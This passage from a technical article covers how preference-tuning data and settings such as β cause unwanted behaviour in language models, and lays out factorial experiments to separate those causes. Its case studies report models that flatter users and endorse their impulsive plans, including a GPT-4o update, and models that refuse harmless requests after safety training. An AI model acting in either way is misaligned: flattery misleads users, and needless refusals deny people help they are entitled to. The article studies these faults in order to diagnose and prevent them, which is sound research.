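None of these label counts involved training a model. Sharma and colleagues came closer to doing so by keeping the candidate answers the same and changing only how they chose among them. For each of a set of misconceptions, they asked a model to write 4,096 answers endorsing it, though some answers refuted it anyway. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that the preference model behind Claude 2 scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an ideal scorer that always preferred truthful answers, the figure was about 25%. The reward caused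 this difference, since only the scorer changed.

The method of optimization may also have mattered. In one test, Sharma and colleagues measured how often a model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with the Claude 2 preference model made this less common, but it became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same preference model. The two experiments also had different starting models and training prompts, so the optimizer is only one possible explanation. Sharma and colleagues left the interaction between preference model and optimizer to future work. They also found sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning, so earlier training stages had contributed to it.

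Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the reward and tracked its effect over time. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a language model judge with a written rubric instead of preference labels. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they did one run with a rubric that emphasized the value and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

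After 10 steps, the emphasized rubrics had raised inappropriate agreement by only 0.34 percentage points relative to their opposites. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and from step 250 onward it was positive for all 20 values. The effect of the reward therefore depended on training time, and a very short experiment would have missed it. The researchers had chosen values that were likely to encourage agreement, and 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can cause sycophancy, but not that a typical one does. It also doesn't show how the gap would change with β or the learning rate.

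Even the right correction to the reward can depend on β. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level. It is

λ = β · log(m_agree / m_correct),

or zero if this is negative. Here m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing responses, and m_correct is the same average over those that correct the user. In the earlier example, where 1% of the agreeing responses have a reward of 10, no penalty is necessary with β = 5, but with β = 1 the penalty has to be 4.4.

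### Two accounts from OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that these changes may have caused the problem together, partly because a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

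This is plausible, but OpenAI published no results for the separate changes or for partial combinations. Its deployment tests did not include one for sycophancy, so "beneficial alone" doesn't mean that no single change increased it. The rollback doesn't identify the cause either, because it reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI had also altered the system prompt the night before, and its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised further work on both training and system prompts.

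Small changes can add up to a large problem without any unusual interaction between them. At the RLHF optimum, adding δ to the reward of every flattering response multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(δ/β). Suppose 1% of answers are flattering and each of three changes adds 0.11 to their reward. With β = 0.1, each change alone triples the odds and raises the rate to 2.9%, which a team could easily overlook. All three together multiply the odds by 27 and raise the rate to 21%, whereas summing the separate increases would give less than 7%. With β = 0.2, the same three changes would raise the rate from 1% to only 5%. OpenAI's account discusses the rewards and their relative weights but not the KL penalty, the learning rate or the length of training, so the settings may have contributed too.

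A later case has a better-documented cause. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt.

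Comparing rewards for outputs with and without a feature gives much stronger evidence than noticing that two changes coincided. The comparison resembles the covariance forecast that Wang and colleagues tested for formatting. The evidence still lacks a model trained in the same way but without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, so a later decline in mentions of goblins could be due to either remedy.

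The habit also spread between models. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but used these words more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many examples containing them in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. Outputs that a reward had shaped in one model may thus have become training data for the next. A developer who compares only the last model's preference data and settings could then miss the original cause.

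### Refusals

The evidence on refusals comes from experiments that changed either the data or the strength of training. Xu and colleagues filtered preference pairs at a fixed β, which raised the share of safe answers, but with PPO the filtered data led to frequent refusals. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, needless refusals rose steeply once KL divergence passed 6. Neither experiment shows whether a dataset that causes many refusals at one β would also do so at another.

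In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) looked earlier in the training process, at the reward model. They compared two public reward models, one trained on three general datasets and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the reward. With HH-RLHF in the training data, the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, and the reward for refusing also increased.

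This is good evidence that the added data changed which responses the reward model scores higher. Revel and colleagues did not train a policy, so they did not measure how many refusals this would cause. An average reward for refusing also does not separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that refuses both more often is safer but less useful.

Changing the share of safety pairs in a dataset also changes either the number of other pairs or the total size. Suppose a dataset has 60,000 pairs, of which 10% concern safety. Raising this to 30% at the same total size means removing 12,000 other pairs, or 22% of them, and the model might then refuse more because it has fewer examples of helpful answers. Reaching 30% only by adding safety pairs requires about 17,000 new ones, which increases the number of updates per epoch by 29%. To attribute the result to safety pairs, an experimenter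 has to control for whichever of these changes the design introduces.

### Falling probabilities and less variety

DPO can make the chosen response less likely, as it did in Lambert's 1-billion-parameter run. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of the theory, attributes this to an asymmetry in the gradient, which supposedly lowers the rejected response's likelihood faster than it raises the chosen one's. The paper states the asymmetry for log-probabilities, but the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities have equal size, βσ(−βΔ). The asymmetry does hold for derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, the derivative is twice as large for the rejected response. β and the learning rate do not affect this ratio.

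The asymmetry doesn't explain why the chosen response would lose probability, though. For that, one has to consider the weights that both responses share. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A small SGD update on one pair moves the weights in the direction g_c − g_r, and the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r.

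The chosen response's log-probability falls if the overlap g_c · g_r is larger than ‖g_c‖². Suppose ‖g_c‖² is 1, ‖g_r‖² is 2 and the overlap is 1.2. The chosen response then loses 0.2 units of log-probability and the rejected one loses 0.8. The margin grows by 0.6, so the loss falls as intended. Large overlaps are more likely when the two responses are similar, such as when they differ by only a few words.

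For this single update, β and the learning rate scale both changes equally, so the pair and the starting model determine whether the chosen response loses probability, and the settings determine how much. This may not hold for later updates, because they start from different weights and include other pairs, and because AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can change the direction of the update. Developers could test this with little extra work, since DPO training programs commonly log the log-probabilities of both responses. The test would need only a sweep over β and the learning rate on two datasets, one with similar responses in each pair and one with very different ones.

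Loss of diversity depends on both the reward and β, at least at the RLHF optimum. Suppose a reference model gives four answers with equal probability, so two samples match 25% of the time. If the answers' rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, tuning with β = 1 leaves the match rate at 25%, while β = 0.1 raises it to 48%. If all four rewards are equal, the rate stays at 25% for every β. A small β therefore reduces diversity only if the reward differs between answers, and large reward differences reduce it even at a moderate β. The training algorithm may matter too; Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues for the algorithm's effect on diversity. Comparing the diversity of two released models would therefore require knowing the reward, β and algorithm used for each.

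### From a dataset to individual pairs

Once a developer has reason to blame the data, the next step is to find the pairs responsible. Regressions like those of Sharma and colleagues and Revel and colleagues give a first description of what the labels or the reward model favor. But models do not learn everything in the labels. Even after training on HH-RLHF, the reward model in *SEAL* scored the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one in 26% of pairs. On 8% of pairs, it was wrong where the earlier model had been right.

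GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models scored correctly, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. Many of the pairs that both got wrong may be mislabeled or ambiguous, so they are worth rechecking, but they are not necessarily the pairs that cause an unwanted behavior.

Influence estimates address that question more directly by calculating how much training on a pair changes a behavior. For one small SGD update on a DPO pair, the change in an average behavior f, such as answer length, is approximately

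η · β · σ(−βΔ) · [∇f · (g_c − g_r)],

where ∇f is the gradient of that average with respect to the weights. The bracket measures how strongly the pair pushes the behavior in a given direction.

The ranking of pairs by influence can change with β, because a larger β shifts training toward pairs with small margins. Suppose the bracket is 3 for pair A and 1 for pair B, and the policy has a margin of 50 on A and 0 on B. With β = 0.1, B has about 25 times the influence of A. With β = 0.01, A has more than twice the influence of B. A developer who used the first ranking to clean the data for a run with β = 0.01 would remove the wrong pair. The margins also depend on the learning rate and the number of updates, so an influence estimate made after one epoch may not hold after three.

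The most direct check is to remove or relabel the suspected pairs and train again. Singhal and colleagues' balancing experiment was one such test, and its weak effect on RLCD shows that removing an obvious imbalance may not remove the behavior. Deleting pairs also reduces the number of updates, so the comparison run should omit the same number of random pairs. Relabeling avoids this problem because it keeps the dataset the same size, as in Wang and colleagues' formatting experiments.

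Removing preference pairs one at a time can miss the cause of a behavior. If a thousand pairs all teach a model to flatter, removing any one of them will usually leave the flattery in place, so each pair will look harmless. Developers therefore need to remove similar pairs as a group and test the effect at the settings they plan to use.

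## Which experiment would separate data from settings on a limited budget?

A team whose two releases differ in both data and settings can separate the causes with a 2×2 swap, which pairs each dataset with each group of settings. The team already has two of the four models, but it should retrain them because the originals may have been trained with older software or on different hardware. It also needs several seeds for each combination.

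If σ is the standard deviation across seeds and each cell has r runs, the main effect of the data has a standard error of σ/√r. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice as large. Suppose σ is 15 words. With three seeds per cell (12 runs in total), the standard errors are about 9 words for the main effect and 17 for the interaction, small enough to detect the 90-word interaction in the earlier example. With one seed per cell, the interaction's standard error would be 30 words, but the team couldn't estimate σ from those four runs because no cell would have more than one.

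The swap doesn't show which setting matters, or whether the labels or the size of the dataset made the difference.

### A half-fraction for five factors

Suppose the team wants to test five factors at two levels each, training with DPO and AdamW at a batch size of 128.

| Factor | − level | + level |
|---|---|---|
| A: labels | Longer response chosen in 50% of pairs | Longer response chosen in 65% of pairs |
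| B: distinct pairs | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| C: β | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| D: learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| E: epochs | 2 on 30,000 pairs, 1 on 60,000 | 4 on 30,000 pairs, 2 on 60,000 |

A full factorial design with all five factors has 32 cells. To choose half of them, the team lists all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D as +1 and −1, and sets E to the product of the four. For example, if A is at + and B, C and D are at −, the product is −1, so E is at −. These 16 cells include five with one factor at +, ten with three and one with all five. Running each cell with two seeds takes 32 runs. *R Package FrF2 for Creating and Analyzing Fractional Factorial 2-Level Designs* (Grömping, 2014) describes one package that can generate such designs.

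In every chosen cell, the product of all five factors is +1. Statisticians write this as I = ABCDE, where I stands for a column of +1s. Multiplying both sides by A gives A = BCDE, since A times itself is always +1. The design therefore gives only one estimate for the main effect of A and the interaction of the other four factors combined. Multiplying by each of the other effects in the same way gives the complete list of aliases, or pairs of effects that the design cannot separate.

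| Effects | Aliases |
|---|---|
| Main effects | A = BCDE, B = ACDE, C = ABDE, D = ABCE, E = ABCD |
| Data with settings | AC = BDE, AD = BCE, AE = BCD, BC = ADE, BD = ACE, BE = ACD |
| Labels with number of pairs | AB = CDE |
| Settings with each other | CD = ABE, CE = ABD, DE = ABC |

Ronald Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935) laid much of the groundwork for factorial experiments. Box and Hunter (1961) classified fractional factorial designs by resolution in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*. Resolution measures the amount of aliasing, and its highest possible value is the length of the shortest word in the defining relation (Beder and Diestelkamp, 2015, *Box-Hunter resolution in nonregular fractional factorial designs*). Here the only word is ABCDE, which has five letters, so the resolution is V.

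At resolution V, main effects and two-factor interactions have separate estimates, and only interactions of three or more factors can distort those estimates. At resolution IV, main effects have separate estimates from two-factor interactions, but some of those interactions share estimates with each other. At resolution III, a main effect can share its estimate with a two-factor interaction. The earlier four-model plan, in which extra epochs seemed to add 45 words, had resolution III.

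A poorly chosen defining word wastes runs. The textbook chapter *Fractional factorial designs* works through a 16-run design for five factors with I = BCDE, in which BC = DE. With the factors above, that design could not separate the interaction between the number of pairs and β from the interaction between the learning rate and epochs. I = ABCDE separates them with the same number of runs.

### What 32 runs can detect

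Each main effect compares the average of 16 runs with the average of the other 16, so its standard error is

σ · √(1/16 + 1/16) = σ/(2√2) ≈ 0.35σ.

A one-factor-at-a-time ablation with five seeds in each of six cells takes 30 runs, but it estimates each effect by comparing only five runs with five others, which gives a standard error of 0.63σ. Using ten seeds for the baseline and four for each other cell lowers this only to 0.59σ. Matching the half-fraction's precision would take 16 seeds per cell, or 96 runs. The half-fraction is more precise because it uses every run to estimate every effect.

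The ablation measures each factor's effect from one baseline, while the half-fraction averages that effect over the tested levels of the other factors. To find the effect of the labels at β = 0.01 only, the team can compare eight of the half-fraction's runs with eight others, which gives a standard error of 0.5σ. The half-fraction can also estimate an interaction between two factors, with a standard error of 0.71σ, which the ablation can't do.

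With two seeds per cell, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 1.05σ or an interaction of 2.1σ at the usual 5% threshold, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. If σ for answer length is 12% of the average, as it was in one of the noisier studies, these effects are 13% and 25% of the average length.

The same 32 runs could instead cover the full factorial with one seed per cell. This design gives the same standard errors and no aliases, but without repeated runs, the team would have to estimate σ by assuming that all 16 interactions of three or more factors are zero. If some aren't, the full factorial overstates the noise, while the half-fraction attributes those interactions to the wrong effects. A team that already knows σ from repeated runs should prefer the full factorial. Other teams can train the half-fraction with one seed, then decide whether to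 use the next 16 runs for a second seed or for the missing cells.

How much the aliases matter depends on how the factors combine. Suppose the new labels add 10 words at the − settings, each of the three + settings doubles whatever the labels add, and the number of pairs has no effect. The half-fraction correctly estimates the average effect of the labels as 34 words. But it also produces a spurious 7.5-word interaction between the number of pairs and β, which is really the interaction of labels, learning rate and epochs (BC = ADE). The first-order theory predicts that these settings amplify the effect of the labels, so small interactions involving the number of pairs deserve suspicion.

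In other kinds of systems, high-order interactions can be negligible. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. None of the interactions among three or four features was distinguishable from zero. Testing half the combinations would probably have given similar main effects.

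### The same design on small pretrained models

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used this half-fraction, with 16 cells and two seeds, to test five changes to a small language model. The study measured validation loss in pretraining rather than behavior after preference tuning, but it shows what the design can find. The baseline had 51 million parameters, and every run used about 300 million tokens. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

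| Change | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks | −0.098 |
| Muon, a different optimizer, for most weight matrices | −0.051 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent memory, in place of six of the eight attention layers | −0.037 |
| Extra normalization | −0.019 |
| A gate on the output of attention | +0.002 |

The first four gains were mostly additive. The largest interaction was between Muon and Gated DeltaNet. If the three-factor interaction aliased with it is negligible, Gated DeltaNet lowered the loss by 0.049 without Muon and by only 0.024 with it. An ablation from the plain baseline would have shown only the 0.049 reduction. The mixture-of-experts models had about three times as many total parameters, and the extra capacity may explain part of their gain.

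A one-factor-at-a-time ablation would have made the gate look useful. When Sengupta added it alone to the baseline, the loss fell by 0.019 in the one seed compared. But the gate made no detectable difference when averaged over the 16 combinations and both seeds. Interactions between pairs of changes don't explain this, because the published main effect and pair interactions predict a change of only +0.001 from adding the gate to the baseline in that same seed. The 0.020 discrepancy is almost four standard errors, so interactions of three or more changes probably contributed, though the design can't identify them.

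A preference-tuning team can run a similar check by training the all-minus cell, a natural baseline that the half-fraction omits, with two seeds. This brings the total to 34 runs. The team can then compare the result with the value that the main effects and pair interactions predict. The difference has a standard error of σ. A large difference would indicate high-order interactions, but a small one would not rule them out, because several could cancel.

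Sengupta's second seed also corrected the noise estimate. With only one seed, Sengupta used Lenth's method, which estimates noise from the spread of the estimated effects and assumes that most true effects are zero. This gave a σ of about 0.020, compared with 0.0036 from the repeated runs. The first estimate was too high because many of the effects were real, and as a result the first analysis could distinguish only the three largest from zero. The repeated runs also established several interactions and the benefit of extra normalization. Lenth's method could fail in the same way in preference tuning, where β, the learning rate and the number of epochs may all have real effects.

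A smaller fraction of the full factorial design needs fewer runs but leaves more ambiguity. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, tested four additions to a coding agent with a resolution IV design of eight cells and three runs per cell. On their validation tasks, document retrieval lowered the quality score by 0.037, and the other three main effects were at most 0.011 in size.

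Their eight averages also give a single estimate, −0.010, for two interactions: one between retrieval and an automatic check at the end of a task, and one between an optional checking tool and stored notes. The estimate is about the same size as the smaller main effects. It may be noise, and if it isn't, the design can't show which interaction is responsible. SAS's software manual *The FACTEX Procedure* recommends a resolution V design where resources allow, and further runs to separate such effects where they don't.

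### Adapting the plan to preference tuning

With AdamW and its default stabilizing constant, β and the learning rate η can be separate factors. With plain SGD, the size of the first update depends on ηβ, so the team could use ηβ as the fourth factor instead of η. For ηβ levels of 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, the learning rates would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ at β = 0.04, and 10⁻³ and 4 × 10⁻³ at β = 0.01. The main effect of β would then be its effect at a fixed initial update size.

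Each epoch level keeps the number of updates the same when the number of pairs changes, at about 469 for the − level and 938 for the + level.

Changing only the labels keeps prompts, responses and dataset size constant. If the new labels come with extra pairs, the − level needs the same pairs with their labels unaltered, like the retrained placebo in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

If the learning rate decays, checkpoints from halfway through the longer runs can't replace the shorter runs, because the learning rate is still high at those checkpoints. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, faced the same problem when they measured how repeating Arabic text affected pretraining. They kept the learning rate constant so they could compare checkpoints within a run, and accepted a higher final loss than a decaying schedule would have given. With a constant learning rate, 16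 long runs would cover all 32 cells of the preference-tuning plan, but the results might not apply to a recipe with decay.

### Runs that share a dataset or a reward model

Two checkpoints from one run share the same seed, so they are not independent replicates. Statisticians call this a split-plot structure, after agricultural experiments that applied one treatment to a whole field and another to plots within it. Jones and Nachtsheim's *Split-Plot Designs* describes an experiment on the corrosion resistance of steel bars. Changing the furnace temperature took a long time, so the experimenters set the furnace six times and heated four bars with different coatings each time. An analysis that treated all 24 bars as independent found a significant effect of temperature (p = 0.003) but no significant effect of coating (p = 0.386). The correct analysis reversed both conclusions, with p = 0.209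 for temperature and p = 0.002 for coating.

In RLHF, a shared reward model can add error that more policy runs won't average out. Suppose the team trains one reward model on each set of labels and uses it for 16 policies, so that any peculiarity of the reward model affects all 16. If reward-model seeds and policy seeds each contribute a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the label effect is √(2 + 1/8) · σ, or 1.46σ, instead of the 0.35σ from policy seeds alone, and more policy runs would barely reduce it. Training four reward models on each set of labels and splitting the 16 policies among them lowers it to 0.79σ. The interaction between labels and β is less affected if each reward model is used for equally many runs at both values of β, because its overall influence on length then cancels.

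DPO has the same problem if every run with 30,000 pairs uses the same random half of the data. Drawing a new half for each run avoids it. If sharing is unavoidable, the analysis needs a separate error term for each level of sharing, as NIST's *How can I account for nested variation (restricted randomization)?* explains.

### Choosing levels and finding curves

Early checkpoints can help the team choose which levels to test. After about 30% of training, Mahadik and colleagues' rankings of configurations had correlations of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final rankings, with the weakest agreement for the largest model. Such early rankings are reliable enough for eliminating a learning rate that ruins the model, but not for estimating effects, since some grow or reverse later in training. The team should finish this screening before fixing the design, because dropping individual cells afterward would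 unbalance it.

Two levels per factor can't reveal a curve, such as the peak in KL divergence that Kruzhilov found between lower and higher values of β. Stat-Ease's *Randomized Factorial Designs*, a guide to design software, offers center points as a check for curvature. These are extra runs with the numeric factors halfway between their levels, which on a logarithmic scale means β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. If their average differs from the average of the other cells by more than noise can explain, at least one effect is curved, though the center points don't show which.

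The next step is a response surface, a smooth function fitted to the outcome. With x for log β and z for the logarithm of the learning rate, the usual quadratic form is

y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂z + b₁₂xz + b₁₁x² + b₂₂z².

A 3 × 3 grid has enough cells to estimate the six coefficients of a quadratic surface. Mahadik and colleagues fitted such surfaces to estimate the best learning rate for each model size. To study attribution, the team would fit one surface per dataset and compare them. If the surfaces differ only in b₀, the data effect is the same at all tested settings. If other coefficients differ, the data effect depends on β or the learning rate. A quadratic can't fit a sudden collapse, so the team should also look at the individual cells.

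The NIST handbook chapter *Process Improvement* recommends running a screening experiment first, then a response surface experiment on the few factors that matter. It also warns that many industrial processes run at poor settings for years even though engineers have optimized each factor individually.

### Cost and reporting

Mahadik and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs give a rough estimate of the compute needed. At 4 billion parameters, a run of 469 updates took about 8 GPU-hours. Training for the 32-run plan would take about 384 GPU-hours at that size and about 880 at 14 billion parameters. Evaluating the nine 4-billion-parameter models took 112 GPU-hours, more than training them, though this included intermediate checkpoints and two judges. Measuring only length and refusals in the final models would take much less.

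Plans of this size often change. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) planned 242 configurations of a document-retrieval system but completed 167, because of limits on access to the language model and problems with the database. It reports both numbers, the reasons, and which effects it could still estimate. A preference-tuning team can prepare for a shortfall by training all 16 cells with the first seed, in random order, before starting on the second. If the budget runs out during the second seed, the team still has a complete half-fraction.

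A report on such an experiment should include:

- the planned and completed cells, with a reason for every missing run
- the defining relation and the aliases
- the levels of every factor, the loss formula, the optimizer and its constants, the schedule, the batch size and the number of updates in each cell
- how the datasets differ in prompts, responses, labels, size and length limits
- what each seed controls, and evidence that changing it changes the model
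- which runs share a dataset sample, reward model or starting checkpoint
- the behaviors chosen before training, how the team measured them, and whether it compares them as differences or ratios
- the result of every run, along with its KL divergence from the reference model and how the team estimated it.

Results for individual runs matter most, because readers can use them to calculate effects the authors didn't consider, as with the gate in Sengupta's study.

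### When a model is too large for 32 runs

Developers of the largest models may be able to afford only a few extra runs. They could run the half-fraction on a small model and test only the important factors on the large one, but interactions can change with model size, as they did in Mahadik and colleagues' experiments. Jeha and colleagues examined small neighborhoods around settings carried over from their smallest model. Within these neighborhoods, the data mixture explained more than 90% of the variation in validation loss at 380 and 600 million parameters, but hyperparameters and interactions explained about half at 1.43 billion.

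Many developers already train several candidates before a release, and arranging them as a balanced fractional factorial design requires no additional runs. With eight candidates and four factors, a resolution IV design estimates each main effect with a standard error of 0.71σ, where σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs. Comparing single runs with a single baseline gives 1.41σ. Eight single runs don't provide a good estimate of σ, so the developer would have to estimate it from repeated runs of a smaller model, whose results may vary more or less than the larger model's.

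If the budget doesn't cover even that, a single run with the new data and the old settings can show whether restoring those settings would remove the unwanted behavior.
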